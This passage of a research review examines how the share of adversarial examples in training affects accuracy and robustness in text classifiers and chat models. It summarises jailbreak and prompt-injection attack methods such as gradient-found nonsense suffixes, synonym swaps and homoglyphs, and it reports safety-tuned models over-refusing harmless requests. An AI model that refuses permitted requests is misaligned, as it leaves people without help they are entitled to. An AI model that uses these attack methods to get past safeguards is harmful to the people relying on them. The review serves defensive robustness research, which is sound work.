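Raghunathan and colleagues analyze this case for linear models with any number of features. Adding correct data always reduces the error in some directions but can increase it in others, and total error rises if the model's mistakes shift to features that matter more in ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples could easily have this effect, because attacks mostly make unusual changes, while the test set consists of ordinary text.

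More clean data remove the problem because they leave less undetermined. For example, a single average-rated review containing only "film" would return b to 0 and raise a to 1. In general, correct extra data cannot raise the error of such a linear model once the combined data determine every coefficient. The increase in error also can be large only if the true relation is more complicated than the one the model had learned from clean data alone.

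In this theory, the model fits all its training examples perfectly with or without adversarial examples, and its accuracy falls only on new inputs. The theory therefore differs from the argument about the training objective, under which a larger weight on the adversarial loss cannot lower the clean loss on the training set. It also does not depend on a lack of parameters. Raghunathan and colleagues reject that explanation for modern image networks because these networks have enough parameters to memorise even randomly labelled photographs.

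Their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs support the view that scarce data contributes to the loss. Adversarial training raised the error on clean images, but by less as the training set grew. They then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, used an ordinary network to label them, and trained a new network on all the images and their adversarial versions, a method they call robust self-training.

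| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra photographs and by 4.6 points with them. The network trained with them was also more robust. There were ten times as many extra photographs as images in CIFAR-10's own training set, but they removed less than half of the loss. More data might remove the rest, but the result is also consistent with part of the loss being permanent.

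Researchers could try this on text, where unlabelled examples are easy to collect. They could use a classifier to label a few hundred thousand reviews, then retrain the model on both the reviews and attacked versions of them. If clean accuracy then stopped falling at large shares of adversarial examples, scarce data would be the likely cause of the loss in text as well.

### When more data cannot help

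More data can remove the loss only if a model can be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that such a model is possible for the usual image datasets. They found that images of different classes lie further apart than the attacks can move them, so a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image could classify both the original and altered images correctly. They attribute the remaining loss to training methods that don't make the output change slowly enough or that generalize poorly. Combining robust training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalization.

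*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that more training data can make a robust classifier less accurate on clean inputs when the attacker is strong. In the paper's simplest model, each input is a single number, drawn with random noise around +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and an attacker can shift it by up to ε. More data improve the robust classifier's accuracy on clean inputs when ε is small, but eventually reduce it when ε is greater than 1.

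The reason is that an attacker with an ε above 1 can reverse the evidence, so a robust classifier should ignore it. With little data, the classifier may overestimate the evidence and keep using it, which helps clean accuracy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and ε is 1.1. The classifier then keeps using the number correctly only if the number's average in the training data, with signs matched to the labels, exceeds 1.1. The chance of that is 46% with 4 examples, 31% with 100 and 2% with 1,600, so more data makes the classifier more likely to discard information that would improve its clean accuracy.

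Min and colleagues also describe an intermediate range, with ε just below 1, in which more data first help, then hurt, then help again. Their proof for this model appears to contain a mistake. If the average in the training data is u and the classifier gives the number a weight w, the worst-case loss is

−w × u + ε × |w|

When u is between 0 and ε, this is lowest at w = 0, but the formula in their proof gives w the wrong sign. With w = 0, the intermediate stage disappears from this model, but more data is still harmful when ε is above 1. Their simulations of a different classifier, which picks a cut-off point, do show an intermediate stage.

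Both cases probably occur in text. Swapping "talks" for "discussions" in a news item removes little evidence that the item is about business, so a classifier with enough data could learn to handle both words equally well. But collecting more clean reviews would not restore accuracy that depended on weak hints an attacker can reverse, as in the two-feature task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Experiments across a wide range of model sizes

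In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of parameter count much more thoroughly than the ELECTRA project did. They trained classifiers from two language model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. The tasks included recognising spam and judging film reviews.

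Their main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the unchanged text. It uses the model's gradients to find tokens that change the model's answer. For example, one work email about a failed download ended in unrelated words that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, a short GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

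*FLUKE* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for Meta's Llama 3.1 models on school mathematics problems. Spelling changes affected 10% of answers from the smallest model and 2% from the largest, which has fifty times as many parameters. For changes involving negation, the difference was smaller, with 22% of answers affected in the smallest model and 18% in the largest. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh linked 40% of ELECTRA-small's errors on AddSent to negation, so increasing model size alone may not prevent those errors.

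Howe and colleagues began adversarial training with models already trained on 20,000 clean examples of the task. In each round, they made 200 new adversarial examples against the current model, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples. The adversarial share was 20% in the first round, 40% in the second, 60% in the third and 80% from the fourth on. The smallest models went through 60 rounds, so they were trained on about 47,000 adversarial examples, counting repeats, and 13,000 clean ones.

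Howe and colleagues report that all the Pythia models kept or improved their clean accuracy during training against GCG. The smallest has about half as many parameters as ELECTRA-small, which collapsed at a 30% share of adversarial examples. If a lack of parameters caused the loss, the smallest Pythia model should have lost accuracy too.

This evidence is weaker than it seems for two reasons. First, Howe and colleagues measured clean accuracy on only 500 examples. For the smallest model on film reviews, whose accuracy was about 86%, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss of one point, though not a loss of 15 or 33. Second, the attack is unusually easy to distinguish from ordinary text. A model can learn to ignore a string of nonsense at the end of a review without changing how it reads the rest, whereas synonym swaps force it to change how it treats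 words that ordinary reviews use.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach the same robustness. If this also holds for word swaps, a larger model could reach a given robustness with a smaller share of adversarial examples. It would still need more computation overall, because each example takes more of it to generate and train on.

Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to fool a Pythia model 2% of the time on the spam task. Each doubling of the computation used for adversarial training increased that amount, but by less than a factor of two. If both sides keep doubling their computation, the attacker therefore gains an increasing advantage against a model of any given size. Larger models reduced the attacker's advantage, and Howe and colleagues expect that attacks would eventually require more computation than defence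 if the trend continued. None of the models they tested had reached that point.

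## Whether robustness gains hold against other attacks

A retrained model can look much more robust in one test and almost unchanged in another. The choice of test therefore affects which share of adversarial examples looks best.

Even a single test yields several figures. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack turns 720 of those answers into errors. After retraining, it labels 880 correctly, and the attack turns 528 of those into errors.

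| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 880 ÷ 1,000 = 88% |
| Attack success rate | 720 ÷ 900 = 80% | 528 ÷ 880 = 60% |
| After-attack accuracy | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% | 352 ÷ 1,000 = 35.2% |
| Successful attacks out of all inputs | 720 ÷ 1,000 = 72% | 528 ÷ 1,000 = 52.8% |

The denominator of the attack success rate changes from 900 to 880, while after-attack accuracy is always out of 1,000. The last row uses Altinisik and colleagues' success rate, so their 72% and another paper's 80% could describe the same model. The apparent size of the gain also depends on the measure, since the success rate fell by a quarter while after-attack accuracy nearly doubled.

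The best share of adversarial examples can depend on whether robustness is measured by attack success rate or after-attack accuracy, because a drop in clean accuracy can lower the success rate even if after-attack accuracy has not improved.

These figures don't show how much effort the attacks took, which researchers measure by the number of words changed or queries to the model. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 edits per text. Against an ordinary search model, misspelling and shuffling words pushed an irrelevant passage to the top of the results 99.7% of the time. Against a model trained on such edits, the figure was still 94.8%, but the average number of edits rose from 63 to 161. The robustness gain of a more strongly trained version looked much larger when attacks were limited to 128 edits and a narrower search than when they had the full budget.

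Measures of attack effort can also be misleading if researchers average only over successful attacks, because this leaves out the inputs on which the attack took the most effort and failed.

### Reused examples and fresh attacks

In a fixed-set test, researchers reuse adversarial examples they made earlier by attacking another model. In a re-attack test, they rerun the attack on the retrained model.

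Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* how much the results can differ. They trained BERT on film reviews, attacked it and kept the altered reviews as a fixed set. Then they trained BERT again on the same clean data, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. The table gives after-attack accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and attack | First model | New seed, fixed set | New seed, re-attack |
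|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, PWWS | 19.2 | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5.7 | 45.4 | 3.5 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 23.4 | 69.9 | 25.6 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1.6 |

The second model was trained without adversarial examples, yet it correctly classified 77% of the fixed TextFooler set for IMDB. An attack stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so its examples usually lie just across the first model's decision boundary. Another model's boundary is slightly different, and many of the same texts fall on the correct side of it.

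Testing every model on the same fixed set of adversarial examples can seriously distort a comparison of different training shares. If researchers make the set by attacking the model trained without adversarial examples, it will be less effective against the other models. Measured robustness will therefore jump at the first share above zero, even if the added training examples did nothing. Testing a second model trained with a share of zero and a different random seed would show the size of that jump.

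A fixed set of adversarial examples is less misleading when the attack doesn't tailor them closely to one model. Jia and Liang tested BiDAF on passages altered to fool Match-LSTM, another reading-comprehension network. Under AddSent, which chooses among at most five sentences, BiDAF's F1 was 40.3% on those passages and 34.3% on passages altered to fool BiDAF. Under AddAny, which builds a string of ten words by repeatedly testing replacements on the model, the figures were 57.1% and 4.8%.

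Yoo and Qi ran both tests on a BERT model they had retrained with their attack, A2T. Their fixed sets contained 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model, so that model's accuracy on them was zero.

| Dataset | Retrained model's accuracy on fixed set | TextFooler success, ordinary BERT | TextFooler success, retrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
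| Short film reviews | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the retrained model resisted 87% of the old adversarial examples, but a new TextFooler attack on it succeeded slightly more often than before retraining. The 87% figure is relevant only to an attacker who prepares texts against another model and can't test them on the retrained one.

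### Blending examples to cover more attacks

Si and colleagues used re-attack tests to evaluate their own training method, AMDA. It adds ordinary adversarial examples to the training data and then blends random pairs of training examples, clean or adversarial:

blended example = λ × first example + (1 − λ) × second example

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula blends the network's internal vectors for the two texts, and it blends their labels the same way. With λ = 0.7, a positive and a negative review produce a blend whose label is 70% positive. Blending gives the model many more training points than the attack could generate as text.

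The next table shows percentages for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT that Facebook trained on more text. "Retrained" means trained with adversarial examples but without blending. The AMDA version shown blends one summary vector per text.

| Dataset and attack | Clean, ordinary | Clean, retrained | Clean, AMDA | After attack, ordinary | After attack, retrained | After attack, AMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
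| SST-2, PWWS | 94.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 41.9 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 94.6 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 55.1 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 97.5 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 49.2 |
| AG News, PWWS | 94.3 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 94.3 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 25.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 |

AMDA gave the highest after-attack accuracy in every row. Ordinary retraining helped a lot on AG News, but on film reviews it gained only a few points under TextFooler and lost a few under PWWS. On IMDB, retraining worsened one measure of robustness under PWWS and improved another: after-attack accuracy fell, but the attack had to replace 49% of the words instead of 37%. With about half the words replaced, some reviews may no longer match their original labels.

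Si and colleagues report that AMDA largely avoids the loss of clean accuracy that ordinary retraining causes, but their test sets are too small to confirm this. The IMDB set has 488 reviews, so the loss of 0.6 points under TextFooler amounts to three reviews.

Part of the benefit comes from blending itself, even without adversarial examples. When Si and colleagues blended only clean IMDB reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 6.4% to 22.3%, a larger gain than adversarial examples produced without blending. On AG News, however, blending only clean items did not help.

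The researchers also varied how much of the training data they attacked, from 25% to 100% on SST-2 and from 5% to 20% on IMDB. If every attack succeeded, adversarial examples made up at most 50% of the training data for SST-2 and 17% for IMDB. Adding more of them did not reliably make the model more robust. In the QA-Attack experiment, by contrast, T5's F1 under attack was still rising when the share of adversarial examples reached 40%.

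### Training attack against test attack

Si and colleagues tested their AMDA models against the same attack used in training. Researchers can check whether robustness carries over to other attacks by arranging results in a grid, with a column for each training attack and a row for each test attack. The diagonal cells show resistance to the attack used in training, and the other cells show transfer to held-out attacks.

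In 2017, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on AddSent examples, which raised its F1 under AddSent by 35.6 points. Under a variant that moves the distracting sentence and uses different fake answers, F1 rose by only 4.9 points, from 34.3% to 39.2%. They conclude that the model had merely learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A larger share of AddSent examples might have reinforced those shortcuts.

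Yoo and Qi's experiments with A2T cover many more combinations of training attack and test attack. A2T is faster than TextFooler because it ranks the words of a text using the gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model instead of a separate pass for each word. It also checks the result with a smaller similarity model. A variant, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from BERT instead of synonym vectors. Yoo and Qi used their default setting and averaged three runs.

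The table shows attack success rates in percent for BERT. PSO is a word-substitution attack that uses a different search method and source of synonyms.

| Test attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, A2T-MLM | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, A2T | SNLI, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 15.6 | 47.2 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 | 61.7 | 48.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
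| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 87.1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 29.9 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |

Training on adversarial examples from A2T cut that attack's success rate by about 70% on both IMDB and SNLI. Much of the gain carried over to other attacks on IMDB, but hardly any did on SNLI. Testing only against A2T would have missed this difference. Across all datasets and models, retraining lowered the success rates of the four older attacks in 59 of 64 comparisons, although many of the reductions were only one or two percentage points.

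How well robustness gains carry over to another attack depends partly on where that attack gets its replacement words. BAE and A2T-MLM both take theirs from BERT, and in seven of eight comparisons BAE succeeded less often against models trained on A2T-MLM than against those trained on A2T.

Yoo and Qi's controls weaken the case for transfer. One of them, SSMBA, produces ordinary extra texts by blanking out random words and having a language model fill the gaps. On IMDB, training on A2T lowered A2T's own success rate to 12.7%, compared with 29.5% for SSMBA. But it was no better than SSMBA against A2T-MLM, whose success rate fell to 61.7% after training on A2T and 59.6% after SSMBA.

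A2T raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, contrary to what theories of an unavoidable trade-off might suggest. It lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.4 points in the two SNLI combinations. On IMDB, BERT improved from 93.97% to 94.49%, or about 130 more correct reviews out of 25,000. Training on back-translated reviews left accuracy at 93.97%, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight combinations, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that the replacement words BERT proposes in A2T-MLM change the meaning of the text more often, which fits the view that faulty examples cause the loss.

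They also varied the number of adversarial examples on IMDB, from none to a nominal one per clean example. The default, a nominal share of 17%, gave the most robust model, but they describe the overall effect of varying the number as small.

### Attacks of a different kind

Word-substitution attacks resemble each other, so transfer between them is a fairly easy test. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, retrained a BERT spam filter on messages with visible changes, such as misspellings, and invisible changes, such as homoglyphs (characters from another script that look the same, like a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a"). Before retraining, the filter caught at least 94% of spam with each kind of visible change but only 41% of spam with homoglyphs.

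Retraining lowered the model's clean accuracy from 99.33% to 98.93% and raised the percentage of legitimate messages it blocked from 0.30% to 0.82%. In further tests, Salman and colleagues left whole groups of attacks out of the training data. Robustness carried over almost completely to alterations similar to those used in training, but a substantial gap remained for homoglyphs. The clean accuracy figure is somewhat uncertain because Salman and colleagues give two different sources for the messages they altered for training, the training set in one place and the test set in another.

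Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. When they trained their ranking model only to resist inserted sentences, the success rate of such insertions fell to 0.2%. But attacks that used the model's gradients to choose token swaps became easier, needing an average of 52 edits instead of 62.

The more strongly the ranking model was trained on misspelled and shuffled words, the better it resisted those edits, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Its vulnerability to inserted sentences also tended to rise with training strength, with a correlation of 0.32. These results concern training strength rather than the share of adversarial examples, but changing the share could have a similar effect, so the best share under one attack might be the worst under another.

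### Equal limits for every attack

Results are hard to compare across papers because each sets different limits on the attack. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences for BERT under the same limits. An attack could change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% of those in a film review. It could choose from 50 replacements for each word, and the altered text had to stay similar to the original. The query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text, or 2,200 queries for a news item of average length and 10,400 for a film review.

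The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained normally, with adversarial examples added to the training data, or with FreeLB++, the team's improved version of an older method that shifts word vectors.

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarial examples | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, clean | 94.5 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 19.1 | 38.6 | 51.5 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 23.5 | 43.3 | 55.9 |
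| AG News, BERT-ATTACK | 27.2 | 42.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDB, clean | 92.1 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 10.3 | 19.0 | 45.3 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 5.3 | 16.1 | 42.9 |
| IMDB, BERT-ATTACK | 5.8 | 7.4 | 39.9 |

Training on adversarial examples raised after-attack accuracy by 16 to 20 points on AG News but only 2 to 11 on IMDB, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. On AG News, the average number of queries TextFooler needed per item also rose from 317 to 405. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that this defence requires knowing the attack in advance, while the vector-shifting methods do not.

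FreeLB++ did better on both clean and attacked text in most tests. This seems to conflict with Altinisik and colleagues' finding that shifting word vectors gave little protection. The size of the shifts may explain the difference, since FreeLB++ removes the usual limit and each additional step can move the vectors further. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps, while after-attack accuracy was highest with 30. Choosing the number of steps by clean accuracy alone would have missed much of the available robustness, and the same could happen when choosing the share of adversarial examples.

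Training with the attacker's synonyms gives a defence a large advantage. Three of the other defences use a list of synonyms during training. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave them the attacker's list, after-attack accuracy under TextFooler rose by 11 to 16 points. A retrained model has much the same advantage when the test attack draws on the same synonyms as its training examples.

### Models that only look robust

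A re-attack test can also overstate a model's robustness if the attack fails for an unrelated reason. Most word-substitution attacks search for swaps that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. If swaps barely change that confidence, the search has little basis for choosing among them and may miss a combination that would change the model's prediction.

One defence in the benchmark, SAFER, classifies many randomly altered copies of each text. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote, although clean accuracy was the same. The votes were often close to unanimous, so the attacker could not see small changes in confidence. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence.

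Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that training can have the same effect by accident. A classifier gives each label a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probability of the one with the higher score is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ T))

where the gap is the difference between the scores and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. If a swap reduces the gap from 2 to 1.5, the probability falls from 88% to 82%, and the attack registers progress. If T is 0.1, the probability stays above 99.9999% in both cases. The predicted label is the same at any temperature, so lowering T changes the model's confidence but none of its answers.

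Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model similar to BERT, using short film reviews. They ran TextFooler first on the original model, then again after adjusting the temperature so that the model's confidence better matched its accuracy. They used the adjusted model only to find adversarial examples, and measured accuracy by giving those examples to the original model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextFooler with adjusted temperature |
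|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, with a very low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, seemed to triple accuracy under attack, but almost all of the gain vanished once the attack could detect useful changes in the model's confidence. Raina and colleagues traced the problem to a step that rescales the training updates and makes the model overconfident.

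Ordinary adversarial retraining produced a smaller gain that seems to be real. The team retrained DeBERTa on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, and it was also 37.4% in their results with adjusted temperatures. Accuracy under three other attacks, BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, rose by only 3 to 6 points. Clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.1%.

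A model trained without adversarial examples did better against those three held-out attacks. Raina and colleagues trained it at a temperature of 200, which pushes the model to separate the scores of different labels more widely. With adjusted temperatures, its after-attack accuracy was 26.8% under TextFooler, compared with 22.4% for the model retrained on DeepWordBug. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.6%. Changing the training temperature may therefore protect better against attacks a developer can't predict than adding examples of one known attack.

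### Attackers who adapt

Testing several attacks separately still underestimates an attacker who can choose among them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the worst fixed attack, which has the highest average success over all inputs, from an adaptive attacker, who uses the most effective attack for each input.

Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 inputs and another on 250, with 100 inputs in common. The stronger attack alone succeeds on 30% of inputs, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 450 inputs, or 45%. Retraining on the first attack could lower its success rate but leave the combined rate almost unchanged if the second attack still works on most of the inputs where the first no longer does.

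Testing only with fixed attacks can make a defended chat model look far safer than it is. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports the percentage of harmful requests or planted instructions that an attacker got the model to carry out. Without a defence, this success rate was 34.0% for fixed attacks and 74.3% for an adaptive attacker. With the paper's strongest defence, the rates were 9.7% and 45.0%. The defence therefore lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points for fixed attacks and 29 for the adaptive attacker.

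*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which defences hold against a fixed set of attacks and fail once someone optimises against them. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports on two models that resisted most adaptive attacks after training on a wide variety of successful attacks. Adaptive attackers succeeded an average of 2.9% and 3.8% of the time, down from about 32% and 14% without the defence. Held-out fixed attacks succeeded 2.9% and 1.8% of the time. The variety of the training attacks may matter more than their number, but a sweep that increases the share of a single attack can't test this.

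### What a sweep over shares should report

A useful sweep would report clean accuracy at every share, after-attack accuracy from a re-attack test, and results for at least one held-out attack that works differently from the one used in training. For a model trained on synonym swaps, an attack that inserts sentences or misspells words would be a better choice than another synonym attack. Counting an input as wrong if any attack succeeds would give a rough estimate of accuracy against an adaptive attacker.

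Every model should face the same limits on changed words, candidate replacements and queries. Howe and colleagues warn that results at one fixed budget support only limited conclusions, so repeating the test with a larger budget would help. If the ranking of the adversarial shares changes, the first budget was too small to settle which share was best. The experimenters should also adjust each model's temperature before attacking it, in case the share affects the model's confidence.

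Yoo and Qi's sweep comes closest to testing whether robustness gains hold against other attacks. They measured clean accuracy and re-attacked every model with both A2T and A2T-MLM. However, they tested only BERT on IMDB, and both attacks work by swapping words.

The main obstacle to running new attacks on every trained model is time. TextFooler takes nearly five hours to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that speed, testing five shares, with five training runs per share and three attacks per run, would take about 15 days on one machine. In a fixed-set test, the model only has to classify existing texts, which helps explain why researchers still use this kind of test.

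## The share of adversarial data in training large generative models

For a model that writes text, such as a chat model, an adversarial example is a prompt meant to make the model give a wrong or harmful answer. The training data pair each prompt with a good answer instead of a label. For a harmful request, the good answer is usually a refusal.

Researchers measure clean accuracy in two ways. They test general ability with exam questions or ordinary requests, and they calculate over-refusal, the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. They need the second measure because a model could achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request.

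Many experiments on chat models vary the share of safety data, which pairs plain harmful requests with refusals. These requests were not selected for their ability to fool the model, so they are adversarial only in a loose sense.

### Sums with misleading arguments

Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, asked models to add two small numbers and inserted a misleading argument before the answer, such as the claim that four apples and seven apples make twelve. To find such arguments, the team asked one language model to justify a wrong sum and kept the text if it led a second model to give that wrong answer. The team fooled every model it tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

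They then trained a version of PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an answer containing the correct sum and 0 for any other. To test the effect of the share, they used the replacing design, building sets of 2,000 examples with different percentages of misleading arguments and training for 4,000 steps on each. The remaining examples contained arguments for the correct answer.

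Freeman and colleagues found that the model learned to resist misleading arguments only much later in training if the percentage of adversarial examples was below a critical level. Above that level, final accuracy was about the same whatever the percentage. Models trained with low percentages did worse on new attacks that the team generated with a different prompt. The paper shows the percentages in a graph, and its text mentions only 95%, as an illustration. The team does not report any percentage above which results got worse.

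However, their comparison could hardly have revealed the kind of peak reported for classifiers. The test on new attacks contained only adversarial examples, and each validation set had the same percentage of misleading arguments as its training set. Neither test measured how the share affected plain sums or other tasks.

The team tracked other abilities during training, and some of them declined. The model's ability to copy short strings after seeing two examples collapsed after about 1,000 steps, when its resistance to misleading arguments was improving only slowly. With 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the collapse came about 500 steps later. Accuracy on sums hidden in short stories did not change, but scores on two unrelated tasks fell considerably. Someone comparing models trained on different shares of adversarial data for 4,000 steps could therefore easily mistake the damage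 from training too long for an effect of the share.

These models are now three years old. Later research has mostly turned to harmful requests and to instructions planted in documents, and much of it adjusts a loss weight instead of the share of adversarial examples. Freeman and colleagues found that larger models were not clearly more robust, and Howe and colleagues later found similarly mixed results over a much wider range of sizes.

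### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained Meta's LLaMA on the result. They took harmful questions from a public collection and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results in percent. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, PIQA tests physical common sense, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

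| Safety examples | Share | BoolQ | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

Bianchi and colleagues found that harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, while general ability stayed about the same. Without any safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. They measured harmfulness with a model trained on human ratings and confirmed the trend with OpenAI's content moderation tool, but they show the scores only as graphs.

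Adding safety examples also made the models refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, a share of 9%, the model responded to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest as if they were unsafe. XSTest is a collection of requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model had apparently learned to react to words like "shoot" and "kill", much as BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage. Over-refusal was therefore already severe at a share far below the 30% reported for classifiers, and the standard benchmarks did not reveal it.

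The form of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" gave less protection against harmful instructions than training on requests for a step-by-step guide.

According to Bianchi and colleagues, Meta's report on Llama 2 found that extra safety data did not significantly reduce helpfulness, given enough data on being helpful. But a model can refuse many safe requests that sound dangerous and still score well on average, because few ordinary requests sound dangerous.

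### Newer comparisons of the mixture

A developer can reduce over-refusal by adding harmless requests that resemble attacks. In one experiment, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on harmful prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones written like jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the ranges across the versions tested, in percent.

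| Measure | 8B model, harmful only | 8B model, mixed | 3B model, harmful only | 3B model, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2.1–3.1 | 5.1–7.9 | 0.9–1.1 | 3.4–6.8 |
| Refusal of harmless prompts styled as jailbreaks | 74–84 | 30–51 | 90–94 | 52–72 |
| Refusal of plain harmless prompts | 32–36 | 14–17 | 44–55 | 14–19 |

In the better mixed version of the 8B model, attack success rose by 3 points, while refusal of plain harmless prompts fell by about 18 points. If attacks and harmless requests were equally common, the mixed version would be the better choice unless one harmful answer did as much damage as six unnecessary refusals. If attacks were less common, a harmful answer would have to do even more damage to change that choice.

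*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) recommends leaving ordinary data out of safety training. Its experiments varied the mix of ordinary and safety data in steps of 25%, and every mix that included ordinary data left the model easier to attack. The recommendation follows if attack success is the only concern. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), the experimenters combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. More general data preserved more of the model's ability but reduced the gain in safety.

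*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* kept the number of safety examples constant, so lower safety shares also meant longer training on other material. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers instead increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring general data's share fixed most of this, but the model still refused some requests for help with a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of good answers to such requests.

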